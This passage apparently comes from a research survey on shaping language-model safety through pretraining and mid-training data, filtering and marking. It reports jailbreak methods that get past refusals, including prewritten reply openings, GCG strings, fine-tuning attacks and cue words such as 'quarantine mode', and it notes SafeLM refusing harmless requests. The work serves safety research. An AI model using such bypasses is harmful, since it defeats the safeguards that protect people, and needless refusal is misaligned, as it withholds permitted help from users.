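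The rewritten text might also have added some facts, because the lessons keep the core ideas of pages that the safe-only model never saw, including accounts of wars and other sensitive events. But added facts should have raised scores in both studies, and they did not. Scores on other tests hardly changed, averaging 37.2% across seven benchmarks for the earliest start and 36.1% for safe pages alone. The more cautious conclusion is that the safety data did not make the model worse at recalling facts.

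### Learning unsafe answers from safe text

Neither study tests whether a particular harmful fact survives rewriting. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world where they could test this. It contains invented drugs and the health effects they cause, alone or in pairs. Forward statements go from drug to effect ("drug B leads to heart failure"), and reverse statements go from effect to drug ("heart failure can be caused by drug B").

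Only reverse statements about dangerous effects count as harmful, because they explain how to hurt someone. Forward statements about dangerous effects are allowed, since a patient might reasonably ask about side effects. The researchers pretrained small 135-million-parameter models on different versions of this world, then trained them all to refuse harmful questions, and every model refused when asked directly.

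They then tried two attacks. In the first, they wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as the word "The", and let the model continue. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on reverse questions about safe effects, such as which drug lowers blood pressure. An attack succeeded only if the model gave the right answer, so the test measured whether a specific stored fact got past the gate.

| Treatment of harmful statements in pretraining | Success with a prewritten opening | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
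|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten to describe the effect as dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, along with all other mentions of dangerous effects | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

The models in the first row were never trained on harmful statements. They learned from forward statements that drug B leads to heart failure, and from safe examples how to go from an effect to a drug. Similarly, in Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrity experiment, practice with some people's facts made other people's facts retrievable. Removing every mention of dangerous effects stopped the models from linking those effects back to drugs, but it also lowered accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

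The harmful facts were easier to obtain after rewriting than after deletion, presumably because a warning about drug B still connects it to heart failure. This is some of the clearest evidence that a safety-minded rewrite can preserve the information an attacker wants. The experiment did not test Maini and colleagues' full method, because the rewriting followed a fixed template and the pretraining data for this version of the world contained no refusal dialogues.

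The harmless fine-tuning also resembled the blocked questions more closely than school mathematics does, because it gave the models practice at naming the drug behind an effect, the skill a harmful question requires. A gate may be most vulnerable to harmless training that resembles the content behind it, as with the novels that brought out other memorized books.

### Safety verdicts between passages

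Li and colleagues propose inserting short safety labels throughout the pretraining text. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each passage as safe or unsafe. The label goes directly after the passage, along with a category if the passage is unsafe. After an unsafe label, they add an end-of-text token so the model learns to stop. Maini and colleagues instead place their tags at random positions, so a tag can come before the harmful part of a page.

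In the artificial world, adding verdicts to the version without harmful statements reduced the attack success rate to 7.6% with a prewritten opening and 2.2% after fine-tuning. Accuracy on permitted questions was 75.0%. The model could presumably still work out the harmful answers, but the verdicts usually stopped it from giving them.

The researchers then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table shows how often these models complied with harmful requests when the attacker had written the first 20 characters of the reply.

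| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in instruction tuning | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Verdicts in pretraining made a useful difference to this attack only when instruction tuning also used them. In that case, the pretraining exposure more than halved the remaining rate. More generally, an instruction format learned in pretraining may affect the finished assistant mainly when post-training continues to use it. Refusal dialogues already resemble ordinary safety-tuning examples, which could be one reason their effect lasts.

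The verdict model also had an attack success rate near zero after training on school mathematics, but under favourable conditions. The researchers assumed that a company controls both fine-tuning and use of the model, which lets it add about 30 of its own training examples to a customer's data and start every reply with the marker that introduces a verdict. Without these two measures, the rate was 20.75% instead of 0% after mathematics training, and 79.5% instead of 7% after training on harmful answers. The method therefore gives much less protection when anyone can download and retrain the model.

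Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. It refused almost all direct harmful requests, but prewritten openings and GCG strings often got past its safeguards. After it was fine-tuned on harmful answers, attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time, and more than 60% of the time with SafeBeam. These rates are not directly comparable with the original ones because Li and colleagues' judge also counted vague or partial help as a success.

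SafeLM refused some harmless requests too. It would not write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, and it declined to help advertise nappies because the request involved children's products. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 13.1%, compared with 27.4% for Li and colleagues' ordinary model, which had trained on a sixth as many tokens. Maini and colleagues found no increase in unnecessary refusals on their own test, which used harmless questions about sensitive topics. But a model's low attack success rate can partly reflect a general tendency to refuse too readily, as with the refusal tuning in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

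### Passing durable refusals to other models

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested SafeLM and asked whether another model could acquire its resistance to fine-tuning without repeating the pretraining. Their main student model was the public version of SmolLM2, which has the same architecture as SafeLM but had ordinary pretraining.

The student writes its own replies to prompts from Maini and colleagues' safety data. At each token, the training compares the student's probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ that SafeLM, the teacher, gives in the same position:

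$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the student's 16 most likely tokens, with both sets of probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. A token adds heavily to this loss when the student considers it likely and the teacher does not. If the student gives a harmful continuation a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token alone adds about 1.96. The training also includes ordinary instruction tuning, so that the student remains useful.

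The table gives average attack success rates on the four benchmarks Maini and colleagues used, all with ordinary decoding. The last column is the average score on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Before mathematics training | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM after safety tuning | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 after safety tuning | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 student, corrected on its own replies by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
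| SmolLM2 student, trained on SafeLM's replies | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2 student, corrected by a teacher without safety pretraining | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

The first two rows support Maini and colleagues' finding that safety pretraining makes refusals last longer, and they show that the effect does not depend on SafeBeam. But the two models differ in more than their safety data. Shang and colleagues attribute SafeLM's low general scores to safety pretraining, whereas the original study found similar scores with and without it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the original raw-text model scored 27.4% and the version with refusals and moral education scored 28.8%. Public SmolLM2 scored 49.6% in the new study, so its pretraining was evidently much stronger in ways unrelated to safety. The original comparison with raw text is therefore better evidence of the safety data's effect.

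The student results bear more directly on gating. The student's refusals became more durable, without any change to its pretraining, when SafeLM corrected the student's own replies. Training the student on SafeLM's replies to the same kinds of prompts did not have this effect, though both methods initially made it equally safe. The durability of gating therefore depends on the method of later safety training as well as on the pretraining data. If instruction-formatted pretraining did make content harder to suppress, a better safety training method might make up for some of the difference.

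The benefit was smaller for Llama models. After mathematics training, the attack success rate of an 8-billion-parameter student was 11.9%, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety tuning. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the rates were 11.6% and 18.7%.

Shang and colleagues also replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on different harmful questions. With no harmful examples, the attack success rate was 21.4% for the SmolLM2 student and 38.4% for the model with ordinary safety tuning. When 10% of the examples were harmful, the rates rose to 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% onwards the student had no clear advantage. SafeLM was more resistant, with a rate of 23.2% when 20% of the examples were harmful and 40.8% when 40% were. Harmful examples can teach a model new answers as well as weaken its refusals, so these increases do not measure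 how much harmful knowledge each model had retained from pretraining.

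## Instruction data in mid-training

Maini and colleagues included their safety data throughout pretraining, and even the run that introduced it latest in the timing study had it in the mixture for 40% of the tokens. Developers of several recent open models add questions and instructions in a much shorter stage near the end of pretraining. The model then begins safety training with recent practice at answering requests, which could make refusals harder or easier to teach.

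### Why the instructions come late

One reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In its simplest form, a step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Developers usually lower $\eta_t$ towards zero at the end of pretraining, a phase called annealing. Each step then changes the model less, but few later steps follow to overwrite what it has learned. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes large gains on many benchmarks from introducing a specialised data mix in this phase.

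Late placement also made memorization more likely in the Hubble models, so a private record in a set of questions added late in training is probably more exposed than the same record placed early in pretraining.

Good text is also scarce, and a short stage lets it make up a larger share of the mix. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to those models, which trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in mid-training. About 20 billion of the mid-training tokens are questions and instructions. That is a fifth of the mid-training mix, but it would be only about a third of 1% of the text if spread over all of pretraining. A short stage also takes little compute to experiment with. To test a new data set, the team typically trained on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with training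 on web text alone.

The third reason is to prepare the model for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues give this reason for including instruction data and "thinking traces", worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

### What the recipes contain

The table groups the sources in Olmo 3's mid-training mix.

| Type of text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4 billion | 32% |
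| Code | 20.0 billion | 20% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 billion | 19% |
| Questions with answers | 13.9 billion | 14% |
| Thinking traces | 8.3 billion | 8% |
| General instructions with responses | 6.1 billion | 6% |

Some of the synthetic mathematics also consists of problems with solutions, so the last three rows understate the share of instruction-formatted data.

The largest set of questions came from Reddit. A language model rewrote posts and comments from academic forums as about 100 million multiple-choice items, averaging fewer than 60 tokens each. Ettinger and colleagues say their question data was meant to improve "knowledge elicitation". In a small test, adding the Reddit items raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 55.6% to 58.8%, but the score on a group of tests that require written answers fell from 53.4% to 52.5%. The gain seems to depend on the type of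 question the model was trained on.

The team also tried several kinds of rewritten text from Nemotron-CC. The question-answer pairs were useful, while the summaries and lists of facts did worse than natural web text. These results favour the question format more than those of Niklaus and colleagues, although many of the tests were themselves questions.

The screening the team describes at length for this stage is for benchmark questions. A program searches the training text for runs of words that match test questions and removes the documents containing them. It found entire test sets, many of them in Flan, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. The program would not flag Tobias Renwick's clinic record or a dangerous laboratory protocol, because neither is a benchmark question.

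Scores on some tests fell noticeably after the team removed the leaked questions. But the data had also contained all of GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and the model did slightly better on it without the leak. The team cites an explanation from another open project, that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. If so, a model can train on an answer and still not benefit from it when the question is in another format.

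NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models follow a similar plan, but the company calls the whole process pretraining and divides it into a phase that favours variety and one that favours quality. The switch comes 94% of the way through training in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and 80% of the way through in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Both reports list synthetic data in the style of supervised fine-tuning, another name for instruction tuning, with separate categories for general, scientific and programming material. The larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also has this data, and its share of filtered and synthetic web text falls from about 49% of the tokens in the first phase to about 38% in the second, leaving more room for specialised sources.

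A model can also train on far more instruction data than Olmo 3 did. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi, whose first phase used about 23 trillion tokens. For the annealing phase, the report lists at least 700 billion tokens of instruction-style data, counting repeats. That is about 25 times the combined questions, instructions and thinking traces in Olmo 3's mid-training. More than half of Soofi's instruction-style data is mathematics, and 87.5 billion tokens are general instructions.

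Most of Soofi's instruction data comes from collections that NVIDIA published, and Olmo 3 uses NVIDIA's question-answer pairs too. A private record included by mistake in one such collection could therefore reach several developers' base models.

### Base models that behave like assistants

A base model trained this way may already act like an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, tested instruction data that included the special markers chat systems use to separate speakers. The resulting base model kept producing these markers in its answers, which disrupted the scoring program and dropped the GSM8K score from 49% to zero. With the same layout in ordinary text, the score was 46%. The team removed the markers and the layout, and separated messages with blank lines.

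They also compared mid-training mixes with and without the instructions and thinking traces, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The average base-model score was 50.7 with this data and 48.8 without it. Mathematics improved most, from 43.1 to 48.7, and written question answering rose from 66.7 to 68.1. They removed both kinds of data at once, so the effect of the instructions can't be separated from that of the traces, and they measured only capability.

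Researchers have studied refusals in base models separately. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests. It also found that an internal signal associated with refusal in chat models was already present in their base versions and responded similarly to harmful prompts. Later that year, a post on the forum LessWrong, *base llms refuse too*, reported that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

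Readers of the post questioned whether these were base models in the usual sense. One noted that the report on Qwen2, a close relative of one of the three, describes adding "high-quality multi-task instruction data" during pretraining. Another suspected undisclosed safety tuning. Instruction data can't be the whole explanation, because the first LLaMA, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. One commenter found that Pythia, an older model with public training data, refused 13%. A prompt that described a helpful assistant raised this to 100%, though many of the refusals were similarly confused. Ordinary web text evidently contains enough refusals for a model to predict one when the prompt sets up an assistant.

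In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that before post-training, Llama-3-8B had a refusal rate of 48%, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. They then searched each model for a small group of neurons that could produce refusals by itself. Switching off this group, less than 1% of the neurons, nearly eliminated refusals and raised attack success rates from 33–48% to around 90%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had much less effect.

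The search itself may account for some of this result. It used examples of refusal and compliance to choose neurons so that the selected group would refuse and the rest of the model would comply. Choosing which neurons to keep can act as a mild form of training, and a comparison with random neurons doesn't control for that. The groups also weren't unique, since separate searches of one model found groups that overlapped by only 26%. Still, safety training that changed only one such group produced fewer harmful answers and fewer unnecessary refusals than ordinary safety training, which suggests that safety training can build on mechanisms from pretraining.

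Some of the assistant's character also seems to form before post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took an internal direction associated with the assistant role from two chat models and applied it to their base versions. The base models then tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. The association with being an AI appears to come mostly from post-training.

The term "base model" therefore means only that a model has not yet been through post-training. Olmo 3's base model fits the definition, although its mid-training included more than a million examples from Tulu 3's instruction-tuning data. This matters for experiments that measure the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with its chat version, because the base model may already have some of the assistant's behaviour.

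### How late data changes the opening of a reply

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, retrained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model on edited mid-training data to see where such behaviour comes from. They split each reply into an opening and a continuation, so the probability of the whole reply is a product of two terms:

$$p_\theta(\text{reply} \mid \text{prompt}) = p_\theta(\text{opening} \mid \text{prompt}) \times p_\theta(\text{continuation} \mid \text{prompt, opening}).$$

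Training can make a model more likely to open its reply in a certain way, or it can change what the model writes after that opening. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. When the researchers started the released base model's reply with a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

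They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller mid-training mix of 10 billion tokens. Starting the reply with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited mix. A small amount of data late in training was enough to make an arbitrary word elicit careful reasoning.

Removing the old cue was less effective. After the edit, the probability that the model would begin with "Okay" unprompted fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. But when the researchers supplied the word, accuracy was still 38.3%, probably because the model had learned the link before mid-training. The link disappeared only when they used "Okay" to introduce new questions in the training data, after which accuracy fell to 0.2%.

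Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that safety training can concentrate its changes in the first few tokens of a reply. If the training mainly makes a compliant opening less likely, the model may still be able to produce the rest of the reply, in which case an attacker could bypass the gate by writing the opening.

The researchers also tested the released base model on 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sounded similar. Starting the reply with an apology made the model refuse both kinds, even a request about stopping a computer program. The reasoning cue made its refusals more selective, closer to those of Olmo 3's post-trained versions. Two openings with the same word but different punctuation and spacing produced harmful responses to 0.2% and 42.4% of the unsafe requests. The base model had evidently learned both to comply and to refuse, and a trivial change in the opening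 could determine which it did.

### Safety Mid-Training

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put safety data and general instructions into the same mid-training stage. They began with about 185,000 prompts from existing data sets, 77% harmless and 23% harmful. A quarter of the harmful prompts were disguised, for example with a fictional scenario.

For each prompt, the base model wrote a short document under seven headings, including relevant knowledge, possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then used the document and a reference answer to write its reasoning and an answer. For harmful prompts, the reasoning explained the danger and led to a refusal or a safe alternative. A larger model judged the candidates, and the researchers kept the best acceptable one. The final data had about 200 million tokens, split between plain documents and chat-formatted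 records of prompts, reasoning and answers. Training computed the loss on every token, including those in the prompts.

This stage lowered the average attack success rate of three Qwen3 base models from 25–34% to 5–8%. Their scores on general tests also rose. The 4-billion-parameter model, for example, went from 47.6% to 73.1%, so it had not become safer simply by losing the ability to answer.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 examples, either half safe and half general or all general. Before this tuning, one comparison model received about 2.7 billion tokens of other safety data from Maini and colleagues' work, and another received about 1.3 billion from a project called Alignment Pretraining. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

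| Training before and during tuning | Attack success, mixed tuning | Attack success, general tuning | General ability, general tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model, its own reasoning examples | 10.8% | 13.6% | 59.4% |
| Ordinary base model, examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 29.1% | 67.8% |
| Maini and colleagues' data | 7.7% | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| Alignment Pretraining data | 7.3% | 14.5% | 73.3% |
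| Safety mid-training | 5.5% | 7.6% | 74.9% |

Safety mid-training gave the lowest attack success rate in both settings, but its advantage over the model in the first row came mainly from a lower starting rate. Leaving the safety examples out of the tuning raised the rate by 2.1 points with safety mid-training and 2.8 points without it. At 8 billion parameters, leaving out the safety examples slightly lowered the rate for the ordinary model that learned from its own examples, from 12.6% to 11.6%.

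This may be because the general examples were unusual. Their reasoning followed the same plan as the mid-training data, including attention to consequences. Tuning the ordinary 4-billion-parameter base model on its own general examples reduced its attack success rate from 34.1% to 13.6%, so helpful answers to harmless requests don't always make a model more willing to answer harmful ones. But the result depended on who wrote the examples. At 1.7 billion parameters, general examples written by Claude raised the rate from 30.4% to 37.3%.

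Reinforcement learning gave clearer evidence of durability. The researchers used GRPO, a method that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces the better ones. When they trained on general prompts alone instead of a mixture of safety and general prompts, the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model's final safety score was 13.2 points lower, while the safety mid-trained model's was only 1.4 points lower.

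Another experiment used the same chat-formatted reasoning data either for ordinary fine-tuning or for mid-training. The attack success rate stayed at 22.8% with fine-tuning, the same as with standard tuning on reasoning examples, but fell to 7.5% with mid-training. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the training stage, but the data came directly after pretraining in both cases. The difference must therefore come from the training settings, perhaps including the loss on prompt tokens, so "mid-training" here refers to those settings as well as to a stage.

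The plain documents added little, and most of the benefit apparently came from the reasoning records, the chat-formatted half of the data. With the records alone, the average attack success rate after tuning was 9.9%, 5.5% and 4.2% for the three model sizes, compared with 9.2%, 5.9% and 3.9% with the documents included. However, the two halves differ in content as well as format, since only the records contain a full line of reasoning and a final answer.

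Another test varied the share of harmful prompts while keeping the amount of data fixed. The attack success rate stayed high when all the prompts were general and fell to zero when all were harmful, but the model trained only on harmful prompts refused far too many harmless requests. A mix with one quarter harmful prompts gave the best balance. The model trained only on general prompts is the closest in the study to an ordinary instruction-heavy recipe, but the researchers measured these models before any further tuning, so the test does not show whether safety training would have been harder with that model.

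### Two models that look equally safe

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied the last text a model sees before instruction tuning. They took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens and trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each. Each copy received a different kind of text: ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, writing about values and AI conduct, mathematics, synthetic educational text, or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests and included unsafe draft answers with critiques or revisions. All six then received the same instruction tuning, which included some refusals.

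After this tuning, the models scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then applied preference training for helpfulness, which lowered every model's refusal rate on harmful requests. The rate fell by 32.2 points for the model that had finished on web text and by 24.0 points for the one that had finished on safety text. Reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic produced a similar difference, with refusal rates falling by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively.

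A safety test immediately after instruction tuning would have missed this. Refusal phrases alone don't explain it, because the writing about values and AI conduct contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection.

The safety text also had to come last. The same model lost 50.7 points on one set of unsafe requests when it trained on safety text before web text, and 34.8 points when it trained on web text first. In the timing study in the previous section, by contrast, safety data continued to the end of pretraining once it had started.

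The benefit depended on how large the 500 million tokens were relative to earlier training. When they equalled about 1% of the earlier tokens, they reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points. At 0.1% the benefit was 3.0 points, with wide variation between runs, and at about 0.01% it was 0.5 points. Olmo 3's mid-training mix is about 1.7% of its pretraining tokens and its general instructions are about 0.1%, so whether to expect a noticeable effect depends on which share is the right comparison. The instructions also do not come last, because mid-training is followed by a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents.

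The model that finished on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and scores from an automated classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model kept a broad tendency to refuse but did not get better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Inoculation with a new token

Safety text in mid-training can also describe bad behaviour and the contexts where it belongs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent a model from becoming generally harmful when its post-training data contains harmful examples. In an existing method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during such training that it is meant to behave badly. The training is then less likely to change the model's general character, and developers leave the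 instruction out when people use the model.

The researchers replaced this instruction with a new token with no prior meaning. They trained NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super base model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly in a special mode marked by the token and normally elsewhere. Many of the documents contained a user's question, a harmful answer, and a note explaining that the answer belonged to this mode. The training also included 300 million tokens repeated from earlier pretraining data. After ordinary instruction tuning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the prompt.

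Without the token, the mid-trained model gave dangerous advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model with the same prompts but no special mid-training. On broader tests of harmful behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The mid-trained model still learned harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German. But inoculation prompting, which needs no mid-training, worked better against dangerous advice and about equally well on the broader tests.

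The researchers trained nine models on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of the documents. The smallest amount had little effect. The best result came at 300 million tokens, where the rate of dangerous advice was 26% and the rate on the broader tests was 19%. At 1.8 billion tokens, the rates rose to 38% and 26%, still well below those of the model without inoculation.

Some of this rise may be chance, since each amount had only one mid-training run. The main model and the retrained one, both with 300 million tokens, differed by five points on dangerous advice. The researchers suggest another explanation, that models learn a described behaviour more readily than the condition attached to it. With enough documents, the examples of harmful answers may outweigh the statement that they belong only to the special mode.

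Prompts without the token could also easily elicit the harmful behavior. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 51%. "Sandbox" and "simulation" had smaller effects. None of these prompts produced dangerous advice before the harmful fine-tuning, so the words alone did not cause it. The method did not work on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results at 550 billion, with settings chosen for the 120-billion model.

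Developers take a risk if they rely on labels to protect sensitive questions and answers in a mid-training mix. If the documents included Renwick's diagnosis with a note that an assistant should never reveal it, the model might learn the diagnosis more reliably than the restriction.

### Habit or foundation

Late instruction data could strengthen a model's tendency to comply before safety training begins. Wang and colleagues provide the best support for this view, because their edits show that a small amount of late data can tie a particular kind of reply to a few opening tokens. The model could still produce the reply after they removed the opening from the data. A base model that has learned to begin with a direct answer may similarly keep that ability after it learns to refuse. The inoculation results also show that examples of harmful answers can affect a model's behavior outside the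 setting meant to contain them.

Alternatively, the data could give safety training a format to build on. The refusal neurons in Yu and colleagues' base models and the success of chat-formatted reasoning in Zhao and colleagues' experiments both support this. Similarly, Li and colleagues' safety verdicts lowered attack success in a base model from 9.9% to 2.9% before any tuning, and to 1.0% in another version of the method.

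The evidence for a foundation is stronger because it includes models that went on to further training. But the mid-training data in those experiments contained refusals or other safety material, so the results support adding such material to instruction-formatted data but are weak evidence about a mix made up almost entirely of helpful answers. The evidence for a habit comes mostly from base models or deliberately harmful fine-tuning, so it does not show that ordinary safety training would fail. Both effects could occur in the same model. Refusals could become easier to teach for familiar kinds of harmful request, while a specific answer, such as Renwick's diagnosis, could become easier to produce once someone gets past the refusal.

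Ettinger and colleagues mid-trained one model with instructions and thinking traces and another without either, which provides most of what a direct comparison needs. The next step would be to include thinking traces in both models' training data, add the same invented patient records to each, and apply identical safety training. Testers could then ask for the diagnoses directly, ask again while supplying the opening of a compliant reply, and repeat both tests after benign fine-tuning.

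## Filtering or marking hazardous text

Developers use safety training and unlearning to try to control what a model has already learned. They can instead remove hazardous text before pretraining, or mark it so that the model learns to treat it differently. Both options make safety depend less on refusals, but rewriting the text can change whether a filter detects it.

### Removing documents before pretraining

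In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some with and some without biology documents that might help someone build a weapon. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a 50-billion-token mid-training mix that was about one-fifth instruction data.

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model list technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the target topics and kept 6,178 of them. They treated any document with two or more of these terms as suspicious, which flagged about 8% of the web text. The stricter filter removed all suspicious documents. A more precise version instead passed them to a small classifier, which returned many of them to the training data. Even the version that needed the most computing power used less than 1% of the amount used to train the model.

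Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test, while guessing would score about 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options, by checking which answer each model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on that test too.

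| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only, in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only, with the classifier added in mid-training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, filtering lowered the scores to about the level of guessing, with little or no loss of general ability. The differences between the filters are too small to show which is best.

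A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed multiple-choice questions that would have taught it the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 such questions, after removing any with suspicious terms. Both models improved by about two points on the biology test, which left a gap of almost ten points between them. The filtered model apparently lacked the knowledge itself, which practice with the format could not supply.

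### Later training and supplied passages

The filtered models also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. That is more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining withstood, though O'Brien and colleagues caution that it is still not much in absolute terms.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Such harmless training can weaken a safeguard added after pretraining, but it can't restore facts that the model never learned.

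Filtering offers little protection when the prompt contains the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked them with and without the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards in the study withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

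Instruction-formatted pretraining could make this weakness worse. Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained on web pages rewritten as questions and answers were much better at answering questions about a supplied passage. A filtered model trained on such data might be unable to answer questions about a hazardous subject on its own but be better at using a document about it. This is an inference, because O'Brien and colleagues did not vary the format.

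The researchers also had a language model replace hazardous facts in the biology papers with false ones, then added the rewritten papers to the mid-training mix. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Changing the facts in a document is therefore not a reliable substitute for removing it.

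### Removing individual words

Filtering out whole documents removes harmless text along with the hazardous text, and it can miss a short hazardous passage in an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for a useful test of dangerous knowledge, so as a substitute the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

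A 224-million-parameter classifier labels each token as medical or not, using the text on both sides of it. The context matters because a word like "virus" could refer to medicine or to computer security. If $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the training loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Loss masking and removal would both stop the model from training to predict "type 2 diabetes" after "Dr Osei diagnosed" in Tobias Renwick's clinic record. With loss masking, those words would stay in the model's input while it learned to predict the rest of the sentence. Removal would also replace them in the input with a placeholder.

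In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. After token filtering, the correctness of their answers to common health questions fell at least tenfold. Scores in general subjects did not fall, except for a slight drop in biology. Token removal also withstood retraining better than RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representations of the target subject. The filtered model needed about 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to match an unfiltered model.

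### Refusal training after filtering

A model that knows nothing about a subject might fail to recognise which questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then giving them new examples of both.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked worst, because the model trained with it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

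This experiment is close to a direct test of gating because the models had different pretraining but the same refusal training. However, it varied whether the models had learned the medical content, not whether that content appeared as prose or as questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it had not. This works when a developer wants a model to refuse a whole subject, but it would be less useful for finer distinctions. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the filtered models' internal activity, the classifiers had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

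### Marking hazardous sentences

A developer of a medical or biological assistant may need exactly that kind of distinction. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, keep the hazardous text and put a special token, or mark, in front of each hazardous sentence. They choose the sentences with a score based on embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. If $e(s)$ is the embedding of sentence $s$, the score is

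$$h(s) = \frac{e(s)\cdot(c_1-c_2)}{\lVert e(s)\rVert\,\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert},$$

where $c_1$ is the average embedding of sentences with keywords about manipulating organisms, and $c_2$ is the average for sentences with clinical keywords. Sentences that score above a threshold receive the mark.

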